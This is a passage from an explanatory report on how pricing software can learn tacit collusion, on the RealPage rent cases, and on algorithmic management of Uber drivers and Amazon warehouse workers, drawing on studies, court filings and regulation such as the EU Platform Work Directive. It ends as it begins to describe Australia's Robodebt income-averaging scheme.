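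Suppose each shop's program now receives both prices from the previous period and weights next period's profit at 0.9 of today's. Suppose also that both programs have come to follow the same rule, which is to charge the high price if last period's prices matched and the low price if they differed. They then charge the high price indefinitely, and each shop's profit of 10 per period is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. A shop that undercuts earns 14 once. Both shops then charge the low price for one period and each earn 4, before returning to the high price. Undercutting is worth 14 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 100 = 98.6, slightly less than keeping the high price.

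The program has to discover this. Say its table still values undercutting at 104 and the high price at 100, so it undercuts. If each trial moves the estimate 15 per cent of the way towards the true value, the first one lowers it from 104 to about 103.2. After nine trials the estimate is below 100 and the program stops undercutting. (This assumes that the rival keeps to the rule and that the other estimates are already right.)

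Nobody has to program the retaliation. When a rival charges the low price, charging low earns 4 and charging high earns 1, so matching a cut is the better reply. Returning to the high price takes more luck, because both programs must try it at about the same time. This can't happen while the programs are still choosing at random, since against a random rival the low price earns 9 on average and the high price 5.5. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) makes the general point that a program cannot learn to collude with a rival that prices at random, because such a rival never punishes a price cut.

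### Two sellers, fifteen prices

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues ran this contest with 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, which is what a single owner of both firms would charge. Each program received its own profit and both sellers' prices from the previous period. It had no information about costs or demand, no way to send messages and no instruction to cooperate. Its table had 3,375 entries, one for each combination of the 225 possible pairs of past prices and the 15 possible replies.

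The programs began by pricing at random and experimented less and less over time. A session ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and measured the result as a profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain is 0 under full competition and 1 under perfect collusion. It averaged between 0.7 and 0.9 across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation. In the two-shop example, where competition yields a profit of 4 and collusion 10, that would be a profit between 8.2 and 9.4.

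High profits alone don't prove collusion, because programs that had learned badly might also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues therefore removed the conditions that collusion needs. Programs with no memory of past prices couldn't punish a rival for cutting them, and they priced almost competitively. When the programs gave little weight to the future, the profit gain fell to 16 per cent, and much of that could have come from the coarse grid of prices they had to choose from.

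The researchers also forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period, then let both programs set prices as they had learned to. The other program cut its price in the next period, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases, and on average it reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4 per cent. The programs never learned to punish a cut with a permanent price war, which a single random cut would have started in a market where rivals keep experimenting.

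The gain was 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four. In early laboratory experiments, people rarely colluded tacitly when there were three sellers and almost never when there were four, although in some later experiments they did about as well as the programs.

### Whether the retaliation is what keeps prices high

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment and found the same high prices and the same dip and recovery after a forced price cut. They then switched learning off and examined the finished strategies. They concluded that the retaliation deters only price cuts that no profit-maximising seller would choose. Other cuts would be profitable, but the programs never try them.

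The original results do not rule this out. In about half of the sessions, at least one program was not giving its best reply to the other, although the average loss was only about 0.2 per cent of profit. Shoppers pay the same price under either explanation, but the difference matters to regulators because economists define collusion by its system of rewards and punishments, and a forced price cut is the standard test for such a system. If programs can fall into high prices and stay there by failing to explore, the test is weaker evidence of collusion than it seemed.

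### German petrol stations

Firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, so researchers have had to look for its effects. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they looked for abrupt shifts in measures of each station's pricing, such as how often it changed its price, by how much, and how soon after a rival did. If several of these measures shifted within about four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. In an early version of the study, about 30 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

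A station might buy the software because its manager already expects a good year, which would make the software look more profitable than it is. The researchers therefore relied on adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any one station.

Adoption raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, but only at stations with a local competitor. According to the 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues, in places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted but rose by 28 per cent when both did. That increase would raise a margin of 8 cents a litre to a little over 10.

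The stations without competitors are the most informative part of the study. They did not gain, as they should have if the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better. The study can't show how the software reached the higher prices, because nobody looked inside it. Two neighbouring stations might each have had a program that learned not to compete, or they might have bought their software from the same supplier. Clark and Ershov (2023) discuss the second possibility, in which a software company acts as a hub and its customers as the spokes, in an article for competition lawyers based on the same research.

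*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) lists further field evidence, including patterns in Amazon sellers' automated repricing that look like tacit collusion. It also cites work by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, who found that when only some sellers adopt faster pricing technology, every seller's prices rise. That result doesn't require software that learns, because a shop gains little from a price cut if its rival can match it within the hour.

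### Traders who hold back

Sellers can avoid competing by keeping their prices high, and investors can do so by keeping their orders small. An investor who knows that a share is worth more than its price wants to buy a lot of it, but buying pushes the price up and reveals the information. Two informed investors would earn more if both bought less.

Suppose a share is worth $10 more than its current price, and every share the two investors buy raises the price by one cent. If each chooses the best order given the other's, each buys about 333 shares and earns about $1,110. If each buys only 250, each earns $1,250. The price then rises by $5 instead of $6.67, so everyone else learns less from it about what the share is worth.

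*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tests whether learning programs would learn this restraint on their own. In its simulated market, Q-learning programs made the informed traders' decisions. The programs kept their profits above the competitive level with no agreement, communication or intent.

The trading programs learned not to compete in two ways. In the first, which resembles the pricing experiments, the programs trade lightly until the market price suggests that someone has traded too heavily, and then they all trade heavily for a while. The second comes from a shared bias in learning. When a program loses money on a large order because of random trading by others, it lowers its estimate of what large orders earn. It then avoids them, so it never learns that they are usually profitable. If every program learns this way, they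 all become too cautious, which makes them money.

The second mechanism is close to what Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe for prices. It also fits the central bankers' worry that similar models will behave alike.

### Would it happen outside a simulation?

The most obvious objection is that the programs in the pricing experiment learn too slowly. At a typical setting, they needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. That would take about eight years if each period lasted five minutes, and more than 2,300 years if a shop changed its prices once a day.

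Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle, and that a firm can train its software in a simulation before using it. To test how well such training carries over, they paired trained programs that had not trained together. The profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20, so most of what a program had learned applied only to the program it had trained with. But the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the time the original pairs took, with a somewhat lower gain than theirs. In financial markets, where a period can last a fraction of a second, programs could interact millions of times in a few days.

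Q-learning is also unusually slow because it updates one estimate at a time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* analyses more advanced algorithms and finds that in some runs they learned to collude much faster. It also cites field evidence that algorithmic collusion took a couple of years to develop, about as long as people took in an earlier case.

A second objection is that the result depends on how the programs are built. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reviews experiments in which collusion gave way to competitive prices when the programs faced new opponents or when their random trials favoured low prices. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), programs in one simple market priced competitively when they were given what every other price would have earned, but charged too much when they were given only what their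 chosen price earned.

But this sensitivity is only partly reassuring, because quite different designs can also produce high prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies a much simpler method, in which a firm estimates demand from its own sales and then picks the best price based on that estimate. If the estimate leaves out the rival's prices, it can make customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Both firms then charge too much, without threatening or punishing each other. Language models have also priced above the competitive level in simulations.

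The hardest objection to answer is that the simulated markets are too simple. They usually contain two sellers that run the same kind of program, face steady demand and choose only their prices. When Calvano and colleagues let a competitor enter and leave at random, the profit gain dropped below 60 per cent and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases. They acknowledge that they changed such conditions only one at a time. They also left out lasting changes in one firm's costs, which would make it hard for a rival to tell whether that firm had cut its price because its costs had fallen or because it had stopped cooperating.

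The simulations show that software can learn not to compete. The German study is the best reason to think that something like this affects real customers, but neither it nor the simulations show how common it is.

### Many landlords, one adviser

Rivals can also end up with similar prices because they take advice from the same source. An adviser to both shops in the example could recommend the high price on the first day, without needing hundreds of thousands of trials.

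RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest American supplier of software that recommends rents for apartment buildings. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of its products used confidential records from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, to recommend rents to those same landlords. A landlord could reject a recommendation or set the software to accept recommendations automatically.

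According to the Justice Department, some of the software's features also favoured rent increases. The software calculated a lower and an upper limit from competitors' data, and it could recommend a rent above the upper limit but never one below the lower limit. For example, suppose the limits are $1,800 and $2,200, and the underlying model is equally likely to arrive at $1,700 or $2,300. The software would raise the $1,700 to $1,800 but could leave the $2,300 unchanged, so the average recommendation would be $2,050 instead of $2,000. RealPage also held meetings at which competing landlords discussed pricing strategies.

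The landlords allegedly knew what they were buying. The department said that they and RealPage spoke of a rising tide lifting all ships.

### Where the RealPage cases stand

The federal government sued RealPage in August 2024 and filed a proposed settlement on 24 November 2025. RealPage did not admit liability, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes in *DOJ Settles Its Algorithmic Price-Fixing Case Against RealPage* (2025). The main terms are:

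- When the software recommends a rent, it may use the landlord's own records and public information, but not competitors' confidential data. A narrow exception lets newer properties borrow data from another metropolitan area.
- RealPage may train its models on confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- Limits on price changes must be the same in both directions, and each landlord must set its own.
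- A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the judgment lasts seven.

RealPage has to follow these terms while it waits for the court to enter the judgment. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, a landlord in the same case, still described the RealPage judgment as pending in July 2026. Perlman (2026) reports in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* that the government defended the settlement in May against a group that wanted tougher enforcement.

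Renters had begun filing their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022. A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Tenants who rented in buildings covered by the software between October 2018 and November 2025 have until 29 January 2027 to claim, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The landlords deny wrongdoing but have agreed to change their practices. RealPage is not on the site's list of settling defendants.

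Several states are still pursuing the company. In July 2026 the Tennessee judge ruled that five attorneys general could seek fines and injunctions, but not compensation for residents already covered by the private settlements (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). In the federal case in North Carolina, RealPage argues that its deal with the Justice Department leaves nothing to decide in the states' claims, and the states disagree (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Because the main cases ended in settlements, no trial has tested whether following the same software amounts to an illegal agreement.

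### A law about agreements

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A firm that decides by itself to charge a high price, or to match a rival's, does not break it. A practical reason for this is that a court can order rivals to stop meeting but can hardly order a petrol station to ignore the prices a rival posts across the road.

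Prosecutors could point to agreements in RealPage's contracts, but two separate learning programs would leave no agreements or messages to use as evidence. Each program tracks public prices and matches cuts, as an honest competitor might, and eventually stops being the first to cut. The owners may not know what their software has learned. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) notes that many jurisdictions outlaw only explicit agreements made through open communication, while algorithms can coordinate through the market itself.

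Some commentators deny that this is collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how traders can have a secret agreement without an agreement, or do wrong without intending to. He is right about the everyday meaning of "collusion", which the law largely follows. But his objection is about what to call the programs' behaviour, and the name does not change how much customers lose.

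Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could make up for the lack of evidence of an agreement by testing the software itself. Investigators can obtain a pricing program and rerun its decisions in a simulated version of its market, which they can't do with a sales manager. Such tests can miss collusion. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes a simulation in which colluding programs passed an audit. The auditor did not know the sellers' costs, so the high prices looked like competitive prices for firms with higher costs.

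State legislators have so far focused on shared software. In October 2025 New York barred landlords from setting rents with software that gathers data from several owners and recommends prices. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm" in any industry, meaning one that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data. Firms may not use one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coerce others into adopting the prices it recommends. The law also makes such cases easier to bring to court. Colorado's legislature passed a bill against rent-setting software in 2025, but the governor vetoed it.

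These laws deal with RealPage's kind of coordination much better than with the kind that programs learn. New York's law covers only housing. In California, two petrol stations that bought separate programs would probably not be using a common algorithm. Even if they had bought the same program, a driver who sued them would have to prove an agreement or coercion.

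## Software that directs workers: ride-hailing, warehouses and offices

Algorithmic management is software that assigns, monitors, pays, rates or dismisses workers, or advises the managers who do. Landlords could reject the rents that RealPage's software recommended, but workers such as ride-hailing drivers and warehouse staff find it much harder to refuse the instructions that similar software sends them.

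The software works in a loop. It collects data about what workers do and uses it to compute a score or an offer. Workers receive the result as an instruction or a rate of pay and change what they do, which produces the data for the next round.

### One trip through the loop

Suppose a passenger in London agrees to pay £24 for an Uber ride. Uber already has the positions of nearby drivers and a history for each one, including declined trips and ratings from passengers.

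Until early 2023, Uber based the fare on distance and time and kept a fixed share, at first 20 per cent and later 25. Any driver could therefore work out that a £24 fare would earn them £18 at the later rate. In February 2023 Uber announced "dynamic pricing" for London, which calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately. According to *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), the calculation uses the time and place, the chance that the driver or passenger will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose. A driver might now be offered £15 for the same trip without seeing that the passenger is paying £24.

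The driver has a few seconds to decide whether to accept a £15 trip. She usually makes £18 an hour, including the time she spends waiting, so each minute is worth 30p to her. Turning down this trip in the hope of a similar one at £18 makes sense only if the better offer arrives within ten minutes. It probably won't if the streets are full of other drivers, so she accepts. Uber records her answer along with her route and her new rating, which gives it more evidence that a driver will make this trip for £15.

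Nobody had to threaten the driver, because the prospect of a long wait makes a low offer acceptable. Binns and colleagues point out that keeping extra drivers waiting costs Uber very little. Outsiders don't know how much a driver's past responses to offers affect her next one. But Uber's chief executive told investors in early 2024 that the company would focus on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", using drivers' preferences and patterns of behaviour.

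### What 1.5 million trips show

People in Britain have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, used that right on behalf of 258 Uber drivers. Binns and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, then analysed the records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Drivers helped them choose what to measure.

Hourly pay fell, but how much it fell depends on what counts as work. A British employment tribunal decided, and the Supreme Court agreed in 2021, that drivers are working whenever they are logged in and ready to take a trip. By that definition, average pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation but before costs such as fuel. Uber prefers to count only the time between accepting a trip and dropping off the passenger, which gives a fall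 from £37.01 to £35.91.

Dividing the first pair of figures by the second suggests that drivers had a trip for about 60 per cent of their logged-in time before the change and about 53 per cent after it. Most of the loss therefore came from longer waits. Dynamic pricing may have lengthened the waits, but so may an influx of new drivers, which some drivers in the study blamed. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay or waiting time. Their sample is also small compared with Uber's 100,000 or so British drivers, and people who ask an advocacy group for help may have had more trouble with the company than most drivers.

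The evidence about how Uber splits the fare is firmer, because the split could not vary from trip to trip while Uber took a fixed share. Uber's mean share stayed at 25 per cent, as the company says, but its median share rose to 29 per cent. On some trips Uber kept more than half of the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Its share tended to be largest on the most expensive trips. For each hour of driving, Uber kept an average of £11.70 after paying the driver, compared with £8.47 in the period from 2020 to early 2022. The study does not mention adjusting these two figures for inflation, which was high at the time, so the real increase was probably smaller than the 38 per cent it reports.

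Of the 114 drivers who worked throughout the year before and the year after the change, 21 earned more per hour afterwards and 93 earned less. Those who earned more tended to accept slightly more of the trips Uber offered them.

Drivers also complained that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. The researchers tested this by training statistical models on one year's trips and using them to predict pay in later years. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on trips from 2023. A model trained on 2023 then scored 0.89 on 2024, so drivers could probably learn the new pattern in time. The score of −54 is hard to interpret, because even a model trained on 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023. Uber had changed how it recorded payments in 2022, which may have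 made the model trained on that year less accurate.

### Who chose Uber's goal

Uber has not published what its software maximises. The trip records are consistent with a company seeking higher profit, quicker pick-ups or both, and its losses on some trips suggest that it does not judge each fare separately. The chief executive's remarks suggest that management set the software's goal, whatever it is. The study gives no reason to think the software acquired a goal of its own in training.

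The end of the fixed share may have been the change that mattered most for drivers. While it lasted, Uber had to pay the driver more whenever it charged the passenger more, but now it can raise the fare and lower the pay on the same trip.

Drivers can't easily tell when this happens. Uber removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly statements and banned drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. One driver who did ask learned that a passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. Since December 2024 Uber has shown drivers its average share for the week, but not its share of each trip.

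A platform can treat its workers less harshly than others do. Binns and colleagues cite a study of the food delivery company Wolt, whose couriers found its automated management more lenient than Uber's.

### Quotas and injuries in warehouses

In a warehouse, a handheld scanner may show a worker's daily target, which a supervisor enforces. According to *Algorithmic management*, a study that developed a questionnaire on the subject, targets based on past performance tend to keep rising.

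Suppose half the workers pick 90 items an hour and half pick 110, and the software sets each month's target at the previous month's average, starting at 100. Supervisors warn anyone who falls short, so the slower half speed up to 100. The average is now 105, which becomes the next target. The following two targets are 107.5 and 108.75, and later ones keep rising towards 110. A manager approved the formula, but nobody decided that everyone should work as fast as the faster half.

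The most direct evidence about speed and injuries comes from Amazon's internal research, described in a December 2024 report by the US Senate's labour committee (HELP). Early in the pandemic, Amazon temporarily stopped disciplining workers who missed its speed requirements and gave workers more time off. An internal study called Project Soteria found that both policies lowered the risk of injury, and the team asked Amazon to make them permanent. According to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*, company leaders refused because the policies might "negatively impact" productivity. The committee says the leaders then redirected the project from reducing injuries to maximising productivity without increasing injuries.

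That redirection changed the objective from reducing injuries to pursuing another goal, with injuries as a constraint. The new objective gives a program no reason to make a warehouse safer than it already is.

Another internal study, Project Elderwand, estimated how many repetitive movements a worker taking items off shelves could make before the risk of a lower-back injury rose. The estimate was 1,940 in a ten-hour shift, about one every 18 or 19 seconds, according to The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*. The committee found that Amazon never made rules to keep workers below that number, because of the possible effect on "customer experience". Workers told the committee that they regularly exceeded it.

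Amazon called the committee's main premise fundamentally flawed. It argued that if speed caused injuries, injuries would have risen as the company became faster, and said they had not. Carrier Management (2024) reports that Amazon also claimed a pilot had shown the Elderwand team's proposed remedy to be "ineffective".

Amazon's first argument is weak because a company's injury rate can fall through better equipment or training even if a faster pace hurts people. Suspending discipline for slow work tests the effect of pace more directly, but Amazon changed two policies at once, during a pandemic that affected almost everything else in its warehouses. The failed pilot is evidence against one remedy, but it doesn't show that a worker can safely make more than 1,940 movements.

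Comparing Amazon with other warehouse companies is less informative about quotas, because the companies differ in many other ways. According to RetailWire's *Senate Investigation Alleges Amazon Ignored Alarming Injury Warnings* (2024), the committee put injuries at Amazon's warehouses 30 per cent above the industry average in 2023.

Research beyond Amazon weakly supports the same conclusion. *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents* surveyed 378 warehouse workers and 592 drivers. People under more algorithmic management were more likely to report distress, accidents and pain. The links were weaker among the warehouse workers, and conclusive only for distress and injuries. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't rule out that employers use more of this software in jobs that were already dangerous.

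It is also unclear how often warehouse supervisors overrule the software. In 2019 the technology site The Verge published a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon said the company's system tracked each worker's rate and automatically generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity. Amazon said supervisors could override the system. The company had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity at one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year.

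### What managers say about the software

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 kinds of software for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. In the United States, 90 per cent said their firm used at least one, compared with an average of 79 per cent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan. More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms had at least ten.

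These numbers are high partly because the definition is broad enough to include software that draws up work schedules, whether or not it uses AI. Tools that punish poor performance were more worrying but less common, with an adoption rate of 14 per cent across all countries, compared with 23 per cent for tools that reward good performance.

Sixty per cent of managers said the software improved their decisions, mainly because it gave them more information and more freedom and let them decide faster. The OECD suggests that workers may also gain if decisions become more consistent and objective. Some of the tools also monitor tiredness or check health and safety. But the managers were judging their own decisions, and they disagreed about whether the software reduced bias. American managers commonly thought it did, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no change or an increase.

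Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used such software reported at least one concern about it. The most common, reported by 28 per cent, was that nobody was clearly accountable when a decision was wrong. Twenty-seven per cent could not follow the software's reasoning, and the same share thought it did not adequately protect workers' health. Like the purchasing officer in the hospital example, a manager who can't follow a recommendation has trouble knowing when to overrule it.

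Consulting workers seems to help. Milanez tested this in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, using a simulated management system and workers from three German manufacturing firms, and found that consultation could improve job quality without reducing productivity. In the OECD's survey, almost two-thirds of firms said they consulted workers or their representatives. TUAC, the unions' advisory body to the OECD, objects in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that these firms mostly consulted managers.

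### Office workers as supervisors

Office workers have more say over generative AI, the kind that writes text or code. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) details the Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of employees who moved into supervising AI. Between 2023 and 2025, Armstrong and Shah's group interviewed executives, managers and employees at more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. Some customer service staff, for instance, no longer talked to customers and instead watched a chatbot do it. The report compares them to machinists who used to operate a mill by hand and now oversee a computer-controlled one.

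Whether supervising machines is a promotion depends on the job. People who supervise a nuclear plant have interesting, well-paid work, while people who watch automated factory machines often earn less. Armstrong and Shah expect a similar range in offices, from tedious checking of machine-written text to skilled troubleshooting. They found no consistent effect on the skills employers required.

They also found that employees had a lot of discretion. Murray writes in *10 levers for shaping generative AI that truly improves worker performance* that staff could choose how and when to use the tools, and could decline to use them when they didn't trust the results. Employees who ignore a chatbot's draft still get paid, whereas an Uber driver who declines a trip gives up the income from it and may wait a long time for another.

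Employers could withdraw that freedom, which arose partly because the technology was still early in its spread. The freedom also doesn't guarantee good supervision. Murray reports that the researchers warn AI can produce convincing work with errors that nobody notices or traces back. They recommend making people accountable for the AI output they pass on, and cite airport security, where random extra checks keep staff attentive.

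Managers also use AI to make decisions about their staff. *Your manager might be asking AI* (Gilman, 2025) reports a survey by the careers website Resume Builder in which about 60 per cent of managers relied on AI for such decisions. Of those, 64 per cent used it in deciding whom to dismiss, or nearly four in ten of all the managers surveyed. Only about a third of the managers using AI for decisions about staff had formal training in doing so ethically. A careers website's poll is weak evidence of how common the practice is, and it does not show whether the managers followed the AI's advice. A language model manages at least one shop itself.

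### What refusing costs

Drivers are legally free to decline a trip, but many are afraid to. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, describe research by Human Rights Watch in a dozen countries, where drivers said they had accepted rides they considered unsafe because they feared that refusing would lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. Drivers in the Oxford-led study suspected that Uber's software sent them fewer offers after they had rejected a few, which one driver called "indirectly forcing the driver to accept". Nobody has shown that the software does this, but the suspicion alone can make drivers accept.

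Workers who refuse together can be more effective than those who refuse alone. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that drivers waiting at Reagan National Airport were switching off their Uber and Lyft apps at the same time, several times a night. After a minute or two the apps registered a shortage of cars and raised the fare, and the drivers logged back in to collect it.

The drivers misled the app much as Navinder Sarao's program misled other traders. They gave it a false picture of supply so that its pricing rule would raise fares, which passengers paid. The tactic depended on the drivers being in one place, where they could talk and see who was cheating, and on their pay rising with the fare. Under the pricing that Uber now uses in Britain, a higher fare doesn't guarantee higher pay, so a log-off there might earn drivers much less.

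Software can also penalise collective action without anyone ordering it to. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose system rewarded reliability and reduced access to shifts for workers who had missed work for any reason, including illness or a strike.

Drivers can also resist by demanding their data. The British drivers' requests led to the first large study of how Uber's dynamic pricing affected them, which Worker Info Exchange now uses in its campaigns. Requests by French drivers contributed to a very large fine against Uber. This approach is slow and needs lawyers and regulators, but drivers can take part without giving up a day's income.

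### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 to protect people who find work through apps, about 43 million of them in the EU. It presumes that they are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. Its rules on software apply more widely, and mostly cover the self-employed too:

- **Monitoring.** A platform may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, collect data while the person is not working, or try to predict whether someone will join a union or take part in a strike.
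- **Information.** It must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and what those systems take into account.
- **Oversight.** At least every two years it must assess how automated decisions affect workers. The staff responsible need the training and authority to override those decisions, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.
- **Dismissal.** Only a human being may decide to suspend or close an account or end a contract.
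- **Review.** Workers can ask a person to explain a significant decision and can have the platform review it. The platform must reply within two weeks.

Platforms must also consult workers' representatives about changes to these systems and give workers a private channel in which to talk to one another.

In many arrangements with a human in the loop, disagreeing with the software is harder than approving its decisions, as it was for the hospital's purchasing officer. The directive tries to make disagreement safe by protecting staff who override the software. It can't make them attentive, and a platform could still employ too few reviewers to look at each case properly.

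The directive also covers only digital labour platforms, so it does not protect a warehouse worker with a scanner or an office worker whose manager asks a chatbot whom to dismiss. The OECD notes that the European Commission's president has called for a separate initiative on algorithmic management.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). The four appear to be Italy, Slovakia, Estonia and Lithuania. Simet and Bacciarelli listed the first three on 1 December, and three days later *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), on the Hungarian news site 444, added Lithuania. About half of the countries without a law at the start of the month were debating one. France's labour minister had said the country would be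 late, and eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The Commission can take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them.

Stawiska adds that unions fear some governments will use the new laws to weaken workers' existing protections. Governments could do this because the directive leaves important choices to them. According to *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article on Germany's debate, earlier drafts listed the signs that a platform controls someone's work, but the final text lets governments decide which signs count.

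It is too early for evidence of the directive's effects. The closest available guide is the EU's general data protection law, which since 2018 has restricted decisions made entirely by computer if they seriously affect someone. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million under that law for incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's systems had suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud or for low ratings, and permanently closed some accounts when ratings stayed low. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator, CNIL, described a "complete absence of human intervention".

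Uber disputes this. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company said it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number excludes temporary suspensions, which also stop a driver's income immediately.

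Algorithms may often deactivate workers by mistake. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. A human reviewer might have caught some of these errors before the workers lost any pay.

The Dutch authority says that Uber has stopped the violations, so a rule requiring human involvement can change what a company does. But the process has been slow, with the first incident now eight years old and Uber's appeal still undecided.

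## Automated welfare decisions: Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A driver who loses an Uber account can try another platform, but someone in debt to a welfare office can't switch to another government. The office can also collect the money itself, by cutting a later benefit or keeping a tax refund. In the 2010s, the Australian and Dutch governments used software to help find benefits they thought they had overpaid, and demanded large sums from people who owed little or nothing. Neither used anything like a language model. The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, relied on simple division.

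### How averaging created a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so that help arrives when earnings are low. But employers report wages to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole year. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services used software to compare the tax office's records with its own records of fortnightly earnings.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software spread a person's annual wages evenly across the year's fortnights and compared each share with the earnings the person had reported for that fortnight. If the share was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference. Anyone who could not explain it received a demand to repay the benefits they would have lost if the averaged figure had been correct.

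Suppose a woman works from July, when the Australian tax year starts, until December and earns $26,000. In January she stops work to study and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the rules, she can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that.

| Per fortnight (invented figures) | July to December | January to June |
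|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | $50 |
| Apparent overpayment | none | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to $5,850, and the scheme's 10 per cent penalty raises the demand to $6,435, although she owes nothing. Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the scheme, had a year like this one, with six months of full-time work followed by six months of study.

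Income averaging gives the right answer only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the inquiry into Robodebt and summarised the results in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Among benefit recipients with earnings, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments and about 5 per cent of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year. More than 80 per cent of the people with variable incomes had periods when their fortnightly earnings differed from their average by more than $200.

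### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years. Before Robodebt, staff picked out the 20,000 or so files with the largest differences each year. An officer read each file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for exact pay dates. Staff used the yearly wage figure as a reason to investigate, and only rarely as the basis of a debt.

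A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. According to its overview, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces, the government planned to review 866,857 cases from three past tax years. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files it had once reviewed in a year.

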